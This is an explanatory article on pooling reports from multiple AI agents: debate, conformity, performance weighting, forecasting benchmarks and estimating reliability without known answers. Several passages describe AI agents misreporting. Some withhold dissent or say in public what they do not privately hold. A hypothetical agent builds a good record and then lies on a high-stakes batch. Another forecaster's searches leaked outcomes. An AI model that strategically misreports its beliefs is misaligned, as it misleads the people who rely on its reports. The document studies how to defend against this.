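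Across 12 models on HiddenBench, a controller with simple fixed thresholds averaged 83%, compared with 26% for agents speaking in turn and 70% for agents that had all the facts but didn't talk. A trained controller reached 77%, so the gain doesn't depend on sophisticated control. However, the comparison seems to mix different sets of runs, because the scores with a controller are all multiples of 1/45, while the others are multiples of 1/195, which would fit three runs of 65 tasks. On a second set of tasks, about group travel, the gain was smaller, with the best controller scoring 67% and agents speaking in turn 50%.

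Hidden profiles are an unusually hard test because the shared facts are misleading. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. For each question, they looked for a minimal set of facts that settles it, then gave each fact to a different agent. A coordinating agent questioned the others one at a time and made the decision. Across eight models, splitting up the facts lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points compared with giving them all to one model. The rate fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find their facts in source documents.

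That second loss limits what forced disclosure can achieve. An agent in HiddenBench can easily state everything it knows because its private information is short, but an agent with a long contract has to recognize which clause matters to a question that depends partly on other agents' documents. Training may help. Park and colleagues rewarded models only for the quality of the team's final decision, and both the decisions and the agents' communication improved.

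### Agreement and accuracy

A decision maker can see whether a group's members agree, but not whether they have pooled their facts. In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) tested how much agreement reveals about pooling. Four agents had to estimate how many workers a business would need in each of three roles. They shared a description of the normal workload, and each knew one private fact about the following week. The group's decision was the median estimate. Gao counted it as accurate if it was within one worker of the full-information answer for every role, and counted the group as agreeing if its members' estimates were within one worker of each other. In a second task, six agents had to notice that two facts described the same contract in different units and that another contract had been canceled. The agents exchanged estimates either with or without explanations.

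| Task and messages (240 runs each) | Accurate | Agreeing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate facts, with explanations | 92.1% | 92.9% | 91.7% |
| Separate facts, numbers only | 3.3% | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| Overlapping facts, with explanations | 68.3% | 41.7% | 38.3% |
| Overlapping facts, numbers only | 0.8% | 15.8% | 0.4% |

A simple case shows why sharing only numbers worked so badly. Suppose the normal workload requires 10 workers and each of four private facts adds two more. Each agent knows one fact and first estimates 12, but the right answer is 18, which no average of the estimates can reach. The agents could have found it by adding all four increases of two to the shared starting point of 10, as the prior-corrected product does with evidence. They hardly ever made this kind of inference, even though the numbers contained much of the information they needed. Adding a fixed sentence without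 any facts to the numbers didn't help.

In the task with overlapping facts, 30% of the groups that exchanged explanations had an accurate median even though their members still disagreed. A decision maker who waited for consensus would have discarded these accurate medians. Among the groups that exchanged only numbers, 15% agreed on a wrong answer. Groups of Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5 that exchanged explanations were both accurate and in agreement in 78 of 80 runs, compared with 10 of 120 for the three GPT-5.6 models. All the models ran with low reasoning effort.

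A correct answer doesn't show that the group has the facts right. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split accurate patient records among GPT-4o agents. Compared with one model that had the whole record, the agents' score for reconstructing it fell from 0.88 to 0.58, but their accuracy on a medical question fell only from 0.94 to 0.88. In the main experiment, one agent's evidence and some of the shared information were false. Across seven models and three sets of medical and disaster-response questions, the groups answered 64.7% of questions correctly but scored only 43.1% for reconstructing the facts. They identified the agent with false evidence in 14.3% of cases.

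Many questions didn't depend on the false facts. In the medical cases, these facts appeared in 14–19% of the explanations for right answers and 61–72% of those for wrong ones. Wan and colleagues then took 100 cases in which the group had answered correctly but kept false information, and generated a broader clinical plan from what the group had kept. In 43 cases, this plan was inconsistent with one based on the correct record, although some of these differences may be ordinary variation between generated plans. A group that answers one question correctly can therefore carry an error into its next report. A procedure that checked conflicting claims and rebuilt the record before answering improved all three scores, and raised answer accuracy by a relative 17.6% on average.

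### Conformity and private answers

Agents may also change their answers because others disagree with them. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) compared three copies of a model that read each other's responses with three copies that reconsidered the question alone for the same number of rounds. They used three open models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters. To find out when an agent's answer changed, they made it answer just after it had read the other responses, before it wrote any reasoning. When an agent in a debate later changed its answer, this forced answer already matched the new one in 49–65% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 13–35% when agents reconsidered alone. In many cases, then, the model had already switched answers before it wrote its reasoning, so the reasoning is weak evidence of why it switched.

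In the model that Batra and colleagues studied most closely, a peer's reasoning accounted for 69% of its influence and the bare answer for the rest, so the agents weren't just copying answers. A peer also had more influence when it was introduced as having a strong record on similar questions rather than a poor one. This made more difference than whether it was introduced as a professor or a member of the public. A decision maker who labels the agents in a discussion therefore also changes how much they influence each other.

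An agent can also state the majority's answer while privately favoring another. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model a group in which only a few agents have the right answer. An agent that disagrees with the majority withholds its view with probability c, and having done so, it adopts the majority's answer with probability a. If it speaks up instead, dissent makes agents reconsider, which adds γ right answers on average for each dissenting statement. In each round, the number of agents with the right answer is therefore multiplied by

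1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The minority grows if this is above 1, which requires c to be below

c* = γ/(γ + a)

For example, with a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the right answer can spread only if agents withhold dissent less than 55% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models on hidden-profile tasks. The further a group's withholding rate was above c*, the less it gained from discussion, as predicted. Instructions to answer honestly lowered the rate, and instructions to value cohesion raised it. Models that reason before answering withheld less but adopted the majority's answer more readily, and switching off their reasoning made discussion more useful. When Mansuri and colleagues made agents running on four models always state their private answers, only GPT-4o-mini benefited. The other three, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public and in private,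 so their groups had no hidden disagreement to reveal.

To get the private answers, Mansuri and colleagues asked the agent the same question in a separate call and told it that nobody else would see the response. They don't claim that this reveals what a model believes. Their measure of withholding also wrongly includes agents that other members' arguments had convinced, because it counts every case in which an agent disagreed with the majority before a round and stated the majority's answer during it.

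Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, used a similar method and found the opposite mismatch. Their groups of ten discussed a factual question for 16 rounds while some members kept asserting a false answer (see "Limiting the influence of dishonest agents"). With three such members, the other agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. Many hedged or avoided the subject in the discussion. The direction of the mismatch may depend on the kind of pressure. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) studied debates with an off-the-record channel and found that social pressure to align made one agent agree more often with the other in public.

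Huang and colleagues checked whether the private answers were only summaries of the discussion. When they explicitly asked agents for their own view, 86.4% of the false answers remained, and hiding which earlier messages were the agent's own made no difference. A second judging model agreed with 87.5% of the labels. But the wording of the question mattered more for some models, and for one of them the share of agents giving the false answer fell from 69.8% to 54.8%. The private answer is best understood as what the agent would tell someone outside the group. That makes it useful to the manufacturer, who should ask each agent separately instead of inferring its opinion from the transcript.

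In groups with no member pushing a falsehood, only 0.6% of agents ended with the false answer. Huang and colleagues had chosen questions for which a test model rarely gave that answer on its own, so this result doesn't show that honest groups avoid shared mistakes.

### Discussion compared with independent answers

On hidden-profile tasks, pooling independent answers fails because nearly all of them are wrong. The case for discussion is much weaker when every agent already has the same information. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts two theoretical results. Choi and colleagues (2025) treat each agent as updating on the others' answers and show that, if the agents are alike, debate leaves the expected share of right answers unchanged, because moves toward and away from the right answer cancel out on average. Hu and colleagues (2025) assume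 that a hidden concept governs the agents' responses and prove that, under further conditions, debate can beat a majority vote. The results rest on different assumptions, so experiments are needed to determine which is closer to practice.

Experiments on debate have also had mixed results. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) cites several evaluations in which debate didn't reliably beat a single model with a good prompt or repeated independent answers. When the methods get equal computing budgets, which one is better depends on the size of the budget. Batra and colleagues tested three models. For two of them, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the initial answers, and the gain for the third was too small to distinguish from zero. Debate also led the agents to agree on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than when they reconsidered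 alone.

Debate also made the agents' mistakes more alike. On questions where the three agents had initially disagreed, twelve rounds of debate reduced the effective number of agents to between 1.02 and 1.07, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when the agents reconsidered alone. By the twelfth round, at least 94% of the debating groups were unanimous. In the shorter debates, groups that began split two to one and became unanimous adopted the initial majority's answer 73–83% of the time. The manufacturer therefore learns little from unanimity after debate that she couldn't have learned from a vote beforehand.

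Better evidence for discussion comes from combining answers given before and after it. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, studied 30 pairings of open models on five sets of questions. Ordinary debate lowered accuracy (measured by the F1 score) by 3 to 8 points on four sets and raised it by 4 points on the fifth, compared with the better model answering alone. Their method lets an agent's new answer replace its old one only if its confidence has risen by more than a learned amount. If the two agents' remaining answers agree, the combined confidence is

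log-odds = w × (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-odds of the two confidences and w is a discount for shared evidence. If the answers differ, the method picks the more confident one and uses the difference between the log-odds in place of the sum.

With w = 1, this is the multiplicative pool, and two agents at 0.80 give 0.94. On questions with known answers, the best-fitting w was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. At that median, the same two agents give 0.86, which is equivalent to extremizing their average log-odds by a factor of 1.3 instead of 2. The discount cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 0.100 to 0.055 with one way of measuring confidence. The method as a whole also ranked right answers above wrong ones better than debate alone did, which helps in choosing cases to refer to a person (see "Turning the reports into a decision").

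Combining only the initial answers worked significantly less well, so the second round helped. This may have been because the agents had another chance to think rather than because of the exchange itself, since Elahi and colleagues didn't compare debate with a second round of independent answers. Batra and colleagues did, and for two of their three models, debate was not clearly more accurate than reconsidering alone.

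## Weighting agents by their past results

The manufacturer often eventually learns whether a batch was contaminated, for example from a later inspection. Once she has a record of reports and outcomes, she can give more weight to the agents that have been more accurate. But a short record mostly reflects luck, and weights based on luck can be worse than equal weights.

### Cooke's classical model

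The best-tested method for human experts is the classical model, which Roger Cooke set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Volcanologists on Montserrat and the World Health Organization have used it. Alongside the questions of interest, the experts answer test questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives three figures, and the true value should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below them. The figures create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.

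The calibration score measures how far an expert is from these proportions. If s₁ to s₄ are the observed shares and p₁ to p₄ the expected ones, the analyst calculates

D = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + … + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

For a well-calibrated expert and N test questions, 2ND approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly by chance. With 20 questions, the ideal counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. Counts of 2, 8, 9 and 1 give a score of 0.83, while an overconfident expert with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4 scores only 0.006. With the same shares over 40 questions, the overconfident expert would score only 0.00002, so the analyst should give every expert the same number of questions.

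Calibration alone would reward experts who give very wide ranges, much as it rewards an agent that reports 0.20 for every batch. The information score therefore measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are, compared with a flat distribution over a range that the analyst sets. It is logarithmic, so halving the width of every range adds only about 0.6. The expert's weight is

calibration score × information score

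if the calibration score reaches a cut-off, and zero otherwise. Suppose the overconfident expert has an information score of 2 and the well-calibrated one has a score of 1. The second still gets about 70 times as much weight.

To set the cut-off, the analyst tries every possible value, scores the resulting weighted average of the experts' distributions (a linear pool) as if it were another expert, and keeps the value that scores best. The linear pool with that cut-off is the final answer. In the long run, experts get their highest expected score only by stating what they believe, so the weights also reward honesty. The method can also be used for yes-or-no questions if the analyst groups reports with similar probabilities and compares each group's probability with how often its claims were true.

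Measuring performance matters because expertise is a poor guide to calibration. In 33 professional studies since 2006, 227 of the 320 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. In 25 of the studies, though, at least one expert was acceptably calibrated. Peer ratings and citations have been poor ways to find these experts. In the few studies that asked experts to rate one another, their rankings were negatively correlated with measured performance. Weights based on citations did about as well as equal weights.

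Performance weights gave the best combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, compared with three for equal weights and four for averaging the experts' stated figures. But this comparison used the same test questions to set the weights and to judge them, which favors performance weights. Robert Clemen raised this objection in 2008 and tried leaving out one question at a time, then predicting it with weights from the others. Performance weighting no longer had a reliable advantage. Cooke replied that this test is biased against performance weights, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in the prediction for that question.

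Later studies split the test questions into two larger sets in many different ways, using one set to choose the weights and the other to test them. Performance weights still beat equal weights on the second set, although their calibration was worse than on the first. The advantage grew with the number of questions used to choose the weights. This is reasonable evidence for the method, but nearly all of it comes from studies run by its practitioners, who chose the test questions.

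In an early study by Cooke and two colleagues, experts' scores on general-knowledge questions didn't predict their performance in their own field. The manufacturer should therefore test her agents on past batches and not rely on their results on public benchmarks. She also has to make sure that the agents can't look up the outcomes. In *AIA Forecaster*, one open model from OpenAI appeared to be far better than its rivals at predicting events that had already happened, which would have earned it more weight. But 17% of its news searches had revealed later information, affecting 57% of the questions.

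### Updating weights after every outcome

Cooke's method sets the weights once. An alternative from the theory of online learning starts with equal weights and changes them after each outcome:

new weight = old weight × exp(−η × loss)

The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. The loss is the agent's score on that batch, and η sets how fast the weights respond. With the logarithmic score and η = 1, exp(−loss) is the probability the agent gave to what happened, so the rule is the same adjustment as in Raiffa's theorem about the two racegoers.

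Suppose A, B and C each start with a weight of 1/3, and the manufacturer pools their reports linearly. The first and third batches turn out to be contaminated, and the second is clean.

| Batch | A, B, C report | Pooled probability | Weights of A, B, C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: contaminated | 0.80, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.53, 0.33, 0.13 |
| 2: clean | 0.30, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.57, 0.25, 0.18 |
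| 3: contaminated | 0.90, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.72, 0.18, 0.10 |

For example, after the first batch the weights are proportional to 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20. After the second, they depend on the probabilities of "clean", so C gains slightly. Over the three batches, the total logarithmic loss is 0.69 for A, 2.08 for B and 2.63 for C. It is 1.45 for the pool and 1.56 for an average with constant equal weights.

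The pool's total loss can never exceed the best agent's by more than ln n, where n is the number of agents. To see why, suppose we don't rescale the weights. Each starts at 1/n, and after all the outcomes agent i's weight is exp(−Lᵢ)/n, where Lᵢ is its total loss. The probability that the pool gives to each outcome equals the sum of the weights after that outcome divided by the sum before it. Multiplying these fractions together cancels everything except the final sum, so

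exp(−pool's total loss) = (exp(−L₁) + … + exp(−Lₙ))/n

The right-hand side is at least exp(−L)/n, where L is the best agent's loss. Taking logarithms gives

pool's total loss ≤ L + ln n

For three agents, ln n is 1.10, so the pool in the example could have lost at most 1.78. The allowance doesn't grow with the number of batches. Over 1,000 batches, it averages about 0.001 per batch for three agents and 0.007 for 1,000 agents. With the Brier score, a rate of η = 1/2 keeps the pool's total loss within 2 ln n of the best agent's.

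This guarantee requires no assumption about independence, calibration or honesty, but it compares the pool only with the best single agent. If the agents hold separate evidence, combining it could do much better than any of them. The manufacturer can therefore enter pooling rules as extra agents. If she adds seven rules to her three agents, such as the geometric pool, the prior-corrected product and several extremized versions, her total loss is at most 2.30 above that of the best of the ten. She doesn't have to know beforehand how the agents' evidence is related.

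An agent that gives probability zero to something that happens loses all its weight forever. The manufacturer can prevent this by redistributing, say, 1% of the total weight equally among the agents after each batch. This also helps when a developer replaces the model behind an agent, because the old record may be weak evidence of how the new model will perform.

Missing outcomes are a more serious problem. If the manufacturer discards suspicious batches without testing them, she never learns which alarms were false, and an agent that raises too many false alarms keeps its weight. She should test some of the batches she discards. When she can't observe outcomes at all, she needs other ways to estimate reliability (see "Estimating reliability without known answers"). She could also let agents stake money on their reports, so that their wagers act as weights (see "Rewarding accurate forecasts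 when they steer the decision").

### Trust scores

A simpler record consists of two counts, the number of good reports g and the number of bad reports b. With good reports in place of heads, the formula from Aumann's coin example gives the agent's expected reliability:

trust = (g + 1)/(g + b + 2)

An agent with six good reports and two bad ones has a trust score of 0.70. A new agent and one with 50 good and 50 bad reports both have a score of 0.50, although we know far more about the second.

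Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed from the late 1990s, represents this difference explicitly. An opinion divides a total of 1 into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With the counts above, these are g, b and 2, each divided by g + b + 2. The agent with six good reports and two bad ones gets 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, while a new agent gets 0, 0 and 1. The probability for an opinion is the belief plus the uncertainty multiplied by a base rate. With a base rate of one half, the first agent's probability is 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70, the same as its trust score.

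To discount an opinion by trust in its source, subjective logic multiplies its belief and disbelief by the trust score and adds what is left over to its uncertainty. For an agent that reports a plain probability r, with the prior as base rate, this gives

discounted probability = trust × r + (1 − trust) × prior

If A has a trust score of 0.70, its report of 0.60 becomes 0.42 + 0.06 = 0.48. On that report alone, the manufacturer would now ship the batch. The formula is exact if an agent's report is either calibrated or unrelated to the batch, and the report itself doesn't show which. It is wrong for an agent with a consistent bias, whose reports need correcting more than discounting.

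Probabilities are also hard to classify as good or bad reports. Even a calibrated agent will often report 0.60 for a batch that turns out to be clean, and counting those reports as bad discards information that the Brier and logarithmic scores use.

A single trust score may also hide differences between subjects. In *Remember and Reweight* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents in a debate look up similar earlier debates. Each agent rates another by the share of the other agent's past answers that were right, giving more weight to those most similar to that agent's present answer. It labels the present answer "high confidence" if this weighted share is above 0.55 and "low confidence" if it is below 0.45. Jin and colleagues report consistent improvements over ordinary debate on questions about mathematics, economics, engineering and common misconceptions. The method can resist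 a mistaken majority, but only if similar mistakes appear in its record.

### Agents whose records mislead

An agent can report honestly until it would gain from lying. Suppose A has earned a weight of 0.90, and B and C share the rest. On a large contaminated batch, A believes the probability of contamination is 0.95 but reports 0.02, while B and C report 0.80. The linear pool gives 0.10, so the manufacturer ships the batch. If A had been honest, the pool would have given 0.94. A's weight drops to 0.18 once the outcome is known, but the batch has already shipped.

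The online guarantee still holds, because the disastrous batch counts as only one among many. The manufacturer could multiply each loss by the value of the batch, but the allowance would then become ln n times the largest value, which is large enough to permit this kind of lie. A good record is evidence about the next report only if the agent can't tell which batches matter. The manufacturer can hide the size of a batch from the agents, or limit the weight that any one of them can earn (see "Limiting the influence of dishonest agents").

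An agent that always lies is easier to handle. Suppose C reports 1 − q whenever it believes q. After ten bad reports and no good ones, its trust score is 0.08. If C then reports 0.10, discounting that report gives 0.19, close to the prior of 0.2. But C believes 0.90, which is the correct answer if C is calibrated, so discounting the report loses evidence as good as an honest agent's.

A decision maker who treats reports as data avoids this mistake, because C's record shows that C gives low reports more often for contaminated batches. An agent's reports are useless only if they are unrelated to the outcome. The online method can also avoid the mistake if the manufacturer adds a mirror image of each agent, which reports 1 − r whenever the agent reports r. This doubles the number of agents and raises the total allowance by only ln 2, or about 0.69. But if C realizes that the manufacturer is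 inverting its reports, it can mislead her by starting to tell the truth.

### Learned weights for language models

Peng and colleagues, whose equal-weight results appeared earlier, also tested how much past outcomes help. They took the forecasts from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that scores models' predictions of future events once the outcomes are known. Their 70 forecasters fell into 16 overlapping groups of 7 to 18, and the members of each group had all answered the same questions, more than 1,000 in total. In each group, the researchers compared the most accurate forecaster with every pair of weaker ones.

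For each pair, they randomly chose half of the questions, found the weights that gave the lowest Brier score on them, and tested those weights on the other half. The weights couldn't be negative, which ruled out inverting an agent's reports, but they didn't have to add up to 1.

| Rule for combining two weaker models | Groups in which a pair matched or beat the strongest model | Share of all 1,121 pairs that did so |
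|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, learned weights | 11 of 16 | 28% |
| Weighted log-odds, learned weights | 8 of 16 | 7% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 8 of 16 | 6% |

With learned linear weights, at least one pair in every group came within 5% of the strongest model's Brier score. In 15 groups, a pair did so even though neither member was within 5% on its own. The pooled forecast also beat both members of the pair in 96% of cases with learned linear weights, compared with 66% with equal weights.

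The figure of 11 groups overstates what a decision maker could expect. There were about 70 pairs per group, and Peng and colleagues identified the winners on the test questions, so someone choosing a pair in advance might not have picked a winning one. The researchers also split the questions at random, so the weights used to predict an event could be based on later events, and parts of the same compound question could appear in both halves.

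Much of the improvement probably came from correcting a shared bias. In the five groups with the clearest gains, the best pair's weights summed to between 0.66 and 0.79, which lowers every forecast. In one of these groups, the strongest model had a Brier score of 0.180, and the best pair, weighted 0.45 and 0.23, scored 0.152. Those weights turn two reports of 0.60 into 0.41. This would help models that overestimate the chance of "yes", as Spiro's three models did. Weighted log-odds can't make this correction, since they leave two reports of 0.50 unchanged and keep two reports of 0.60 above 0.50.

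As a check, Peng and colleagues recalibrated each weaker model separately, multiplying its log-odds by a factor and adding a constant, both learned from past outcomes. Without any pooling, the best recalibrated model matched the strongest model in seven of the 16 groups. It matched the best pair in only two, so combining models did help. But they did not recalibrate the strongest model, and the comparison would have been fairer if they had.

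Adding more models made little difference. The learned linear pool succeeded in 12 groups with three weaker models and in 11 with four or five. Each extra model adds a weight to estimate and may largely repeat the others' errors. Pairs of models that together cost less than the strongest model matched it in only two groups.

### The AIA Forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* describes a system, built by the investment firm Bridgewater, that combines several of the methods covered so far. Ten runs of OpenAI's o3 model work independently, each searching for news, deciding what to look up next and reporting a probability. A supervisor agent then reads their reasoning, identifies disagreements, such as conflicting claims about how often similar events have happened, and runs its own searches to settle them. The system uses the supervisor's revised forecast if the supervisor is highly confident in it, and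 the average of the ten forecasts otherwise.

The last step multiplies the log-odds by √3, or about 1.73, which turns 0.70 into 0.81. This fixed correction, called extremizing, moves probabilities away from one half to counter the models' tendency to hedge. Bridgewater's researchers took the factor from earlier theoretical work to avoid fitting it to their test questions.

They compared the system with superforecasters, people with a record of exceptionally accurate predictions. They used 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024 and a harder set of 1,610 questions from 322 active prediction markets. In these markets, traders bet on events, and the price serves as a probability.

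| Forecaster | Brier score, ForecastBench | Brier score, market set |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public (median) | 0.145 | |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.111 | |
| Market price | | 0.111 |
| o3 alone | 0.122 | 0.132 |
| Full system | 0.108 | 0.126 |

The difference between the system and the superforecasters was not statistically significant. On the second set, the system did worse than the market, but a weighted average with about a third of the weight on the system and two thirds on the market price scored 0.106, better than either alone. On only 76 ForecastBench questions, the same kind of average with learned weights scored 0.079, slightly worse than the system's own 0.075. With so few outcomes, the weights were very uncertain, and the 95% interval for the system's share ran from 0.42 to 1.

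The researchers used the ForecastBench questions to test which parts mattered. Removing search worsened the score from 0.114 to 0.123. A single run scored 0.118, while the plain average, median and trimmed mean of ten runs all scored 0.114. On the market set, most of the gain from averaging came from the first five runs.

A supervisor that only read the ten forecasts and produced its own scored 0.117, worse than the plain average's 0.1140, because it gave outliers too much weight. When it could also search, it scored 0.1125. The correction made a bigger difference, improving the plain average to 0.1076. The full system's reported score is also 0.1076, so it is unclear how much the supervisor contributed to it.

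Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tried a similar supervisor on later ForecastBench questions and found that it did worse than the plain average. The result is preliminary, and this supervisor saw the agents' reasoning but not their probabilities. Recalibrating the forecasts of a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, didn't clearly help either. The best correction seems to depend on the model, so a decision maker should check it again when she changes models.

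*AI forecasting in 2026* points out that the ForecastBench comparison used events whose outcomes were already known, so searches could have revealed the answers. Bridgewater's researchers estimated that 1.65% of search results did. Replacing the forecast with 0.50 on every question with at least five suspicious results barely changed the score, from 0.1159 to 0.1166. The researchers also tested the system on markets that were still open, which rules out leaks. On the 64 markets that closed in time, the system scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111, but 64 is too few to show which forecasts better.

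### Where ForecastBench results stand

AI systems have since caught up with the human baseline on live questions. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, an earlier post by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, put superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead and projected parity for November 2026. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system led, and it too combines several models' forecasts and has another model produce the final one. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

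The human forecasts date from 2024, so the benchmark must adjust for difficulty to compare scores on different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that forecasts from 2024 can't show how superforecasters would do today. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

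A second objection, which matters more for pooling, is that a model can score well on market questions by repeating the current market price, which it may see. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared the forecasters on ForecastBench with the prices they had received. By August 2026, 442 of them had done worse than the price, and none had clearly beaten it after correcting for the 527 tests. A decision maker who already knows the price should therefore weight an agent by how much it improves on that price, which its overall score doesn't show.

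A tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus provides fresh human forecasts. In the summer 2026 season, a team of the ten best AI forecasters finished 0.26 points per question behind ten professional human forecasters, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had been 20 points behind. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that the open problem is how well they do on other kinds, such as conditional forecasts.

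In the same tournament, a team of all 274 AI forecasters finished 12 points behind the professionals. Including every forecaster lowered the team's score by far more than the gap that remained between the best AI team and the professionals. This gives the manufacturer a reason to exclude agents with weak past results, provided she selects agents using earlier questions than those she uses to judge the team.

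## Estimating reliability without known answers

Even if the manufacturer never learns the outcomes, she can see how often her agents agree. If their errors are independent, she can work out how accurate each one is from those agreement rates.

Suppose the agents answer yes or no, and agent i is right with probability pᵢ whether or not the batch is contaminated. Two agents agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

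aᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)

Let sᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, which is 0 for an agent that tosses a coin and 1 for an agent that is always right. The equation then becomes

2aᵢⱼ − 1 = sᵢsⱼ

Three agents give three of these products, and for the first agent

s₁² = (s₁s₂)(s₁s₃)/(s₂s₃)

For example, suppose agents 1 and 2 agree on 74% of batches, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so s₁² is 0.64 and agent 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for agent 2 and 70% for agent 3. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so the manufacturer has to assume that most of her agents do better than chance.

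An agent may also be better at recognizing contaminated batches than clean ones. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) shows how to estimate the two accuracies separately when the share of contaminated batches is known. The estimates converge on the true values as the number of batches grows, again provided that the agents' errors are independent.

### The Dawid-Skene procedure

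The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who wanted to measure errors in patient records when nobody knew the true entries. It has four steps:

1. Guess the answer to every question, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each agent's error rate by comparing its answers with the guesses.
3. Re-estimate the answers, giving more weight to agents with lower error rates.
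4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose five new agents, D to H, judge eight batches, and contaminated and clean batches are equally common. In the table, + means "contaminated" and − means "clean". The estimated accuracy is calculated with the trust-score formula from the previous section, but with matches to the guessed answers replacing good reports.

| Agent | Answers on batches 1 to 8 | Matches with majority | Accuracy, first pass | Accuracy, second pass |
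|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | + − + − + − + + | 7 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| E | + − + − + − + + | 7 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| F | + − − + + − + − | 6 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| G | + + + − − − + − | 6 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| H | − − + − + + − − | 5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Majority | + − + − + − + − | | | |

Step 3 needs a weight for each agent. If an agent with accuracy p answers "contaminated", the likelihood ratio is p/(1 − p), and if it answers "clean", the ratio is the inverse. With independent errors, this gives

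log-odds = prior log-odds + (sum of w for agents answering +) − (sum of w for agents answering −)

where

w = ln(p/(1 − p))

According to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that this weighted vote is the best possible rule when errors are independent and the accuracies are known. The vote is the prior-corrected product applied to yes-or-no answers. An agent with 0.90 accuracy has a weight of 2.20 and one with 0.60 accuracy has a weight of 0.41, so six of the weaker agents are needed to outvote the stronger one.

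On batch 8, three agents answer "clean" and two answer "contaminated". With the first-pass accuracies, the odds of contamination are

(4 × 4)/(2.33 × 2.33 × 1.5) = 1.96

or a probability of 0.66. The guess for batch 8 therefore changes to "contaminated", while the other seven stay the same. D and E now match every guess, and the other three agents each lose a match. With the second-pass accuracies, the probability for batch 8 rises to 0.97. No guess changes after that, so the procedure stops.

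Dawid and Skene's own version keeps probabilities instead of firm guesses, so a batch at 0.66 counts as two thirds contaminated when it re-estimates the error rates. It also estimates how common each answer is and gives each agent separate error rates for each true answer. If an agent raises the alarm for 90% of contaminated batches and 40% of clean ones, its alarm multiplies the odds of contamination by only 2.25, but its silence divides them by 6. The model allows any number of possible answers, so the manufacturer could apply it to reported probabilities by treating ranges such as "below 0.2" as answers.

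### When agents are copies

D and E gave identical answers, and the table can't show whether they are two good agents or one model running under two names. If they are copies, they should share one vote. Repeating the procedure with a shared vote gives D and E an accuracy of 0.80 and lowers the probability for batch 8 from 0.97 to 0.33, so the manufacturer's decision depends on whether they are copies.

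Copies can badly distort the estimates from the three-agent formula. Suppose agents 1 and 2 are copies that are right 60% of the time, and agent 3 is independent and right 90% of the time. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with agent 3 on 58% of batches. The formula then estimates the copies' accuracy at 100% and agent 3's at 58%. Rewarding agents for agreeing causes a similar problem (see "Rewarding honesty when the truth is never observed").

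More data wouldn't help, because once errors may be dependent, three agents have seven unknown error rates: one for each agent, one for each pair being wrong together, and one for all three being wrong together. Their yes-or-no answers provide only three rates of pairwise agreement, which also determine how often all three agree. *Agreement Rate Initialized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Ensemble Classifier Aggregation* (2018) notes that an earlier method had to add assumptions for this reason, for example that the agents are as independent as possible. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) instead assumes that agents fall into groups whose members share a hidden influence, but even then different sets of error rates can sometimes produce the same answers.

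### Counting near-copies as one vote

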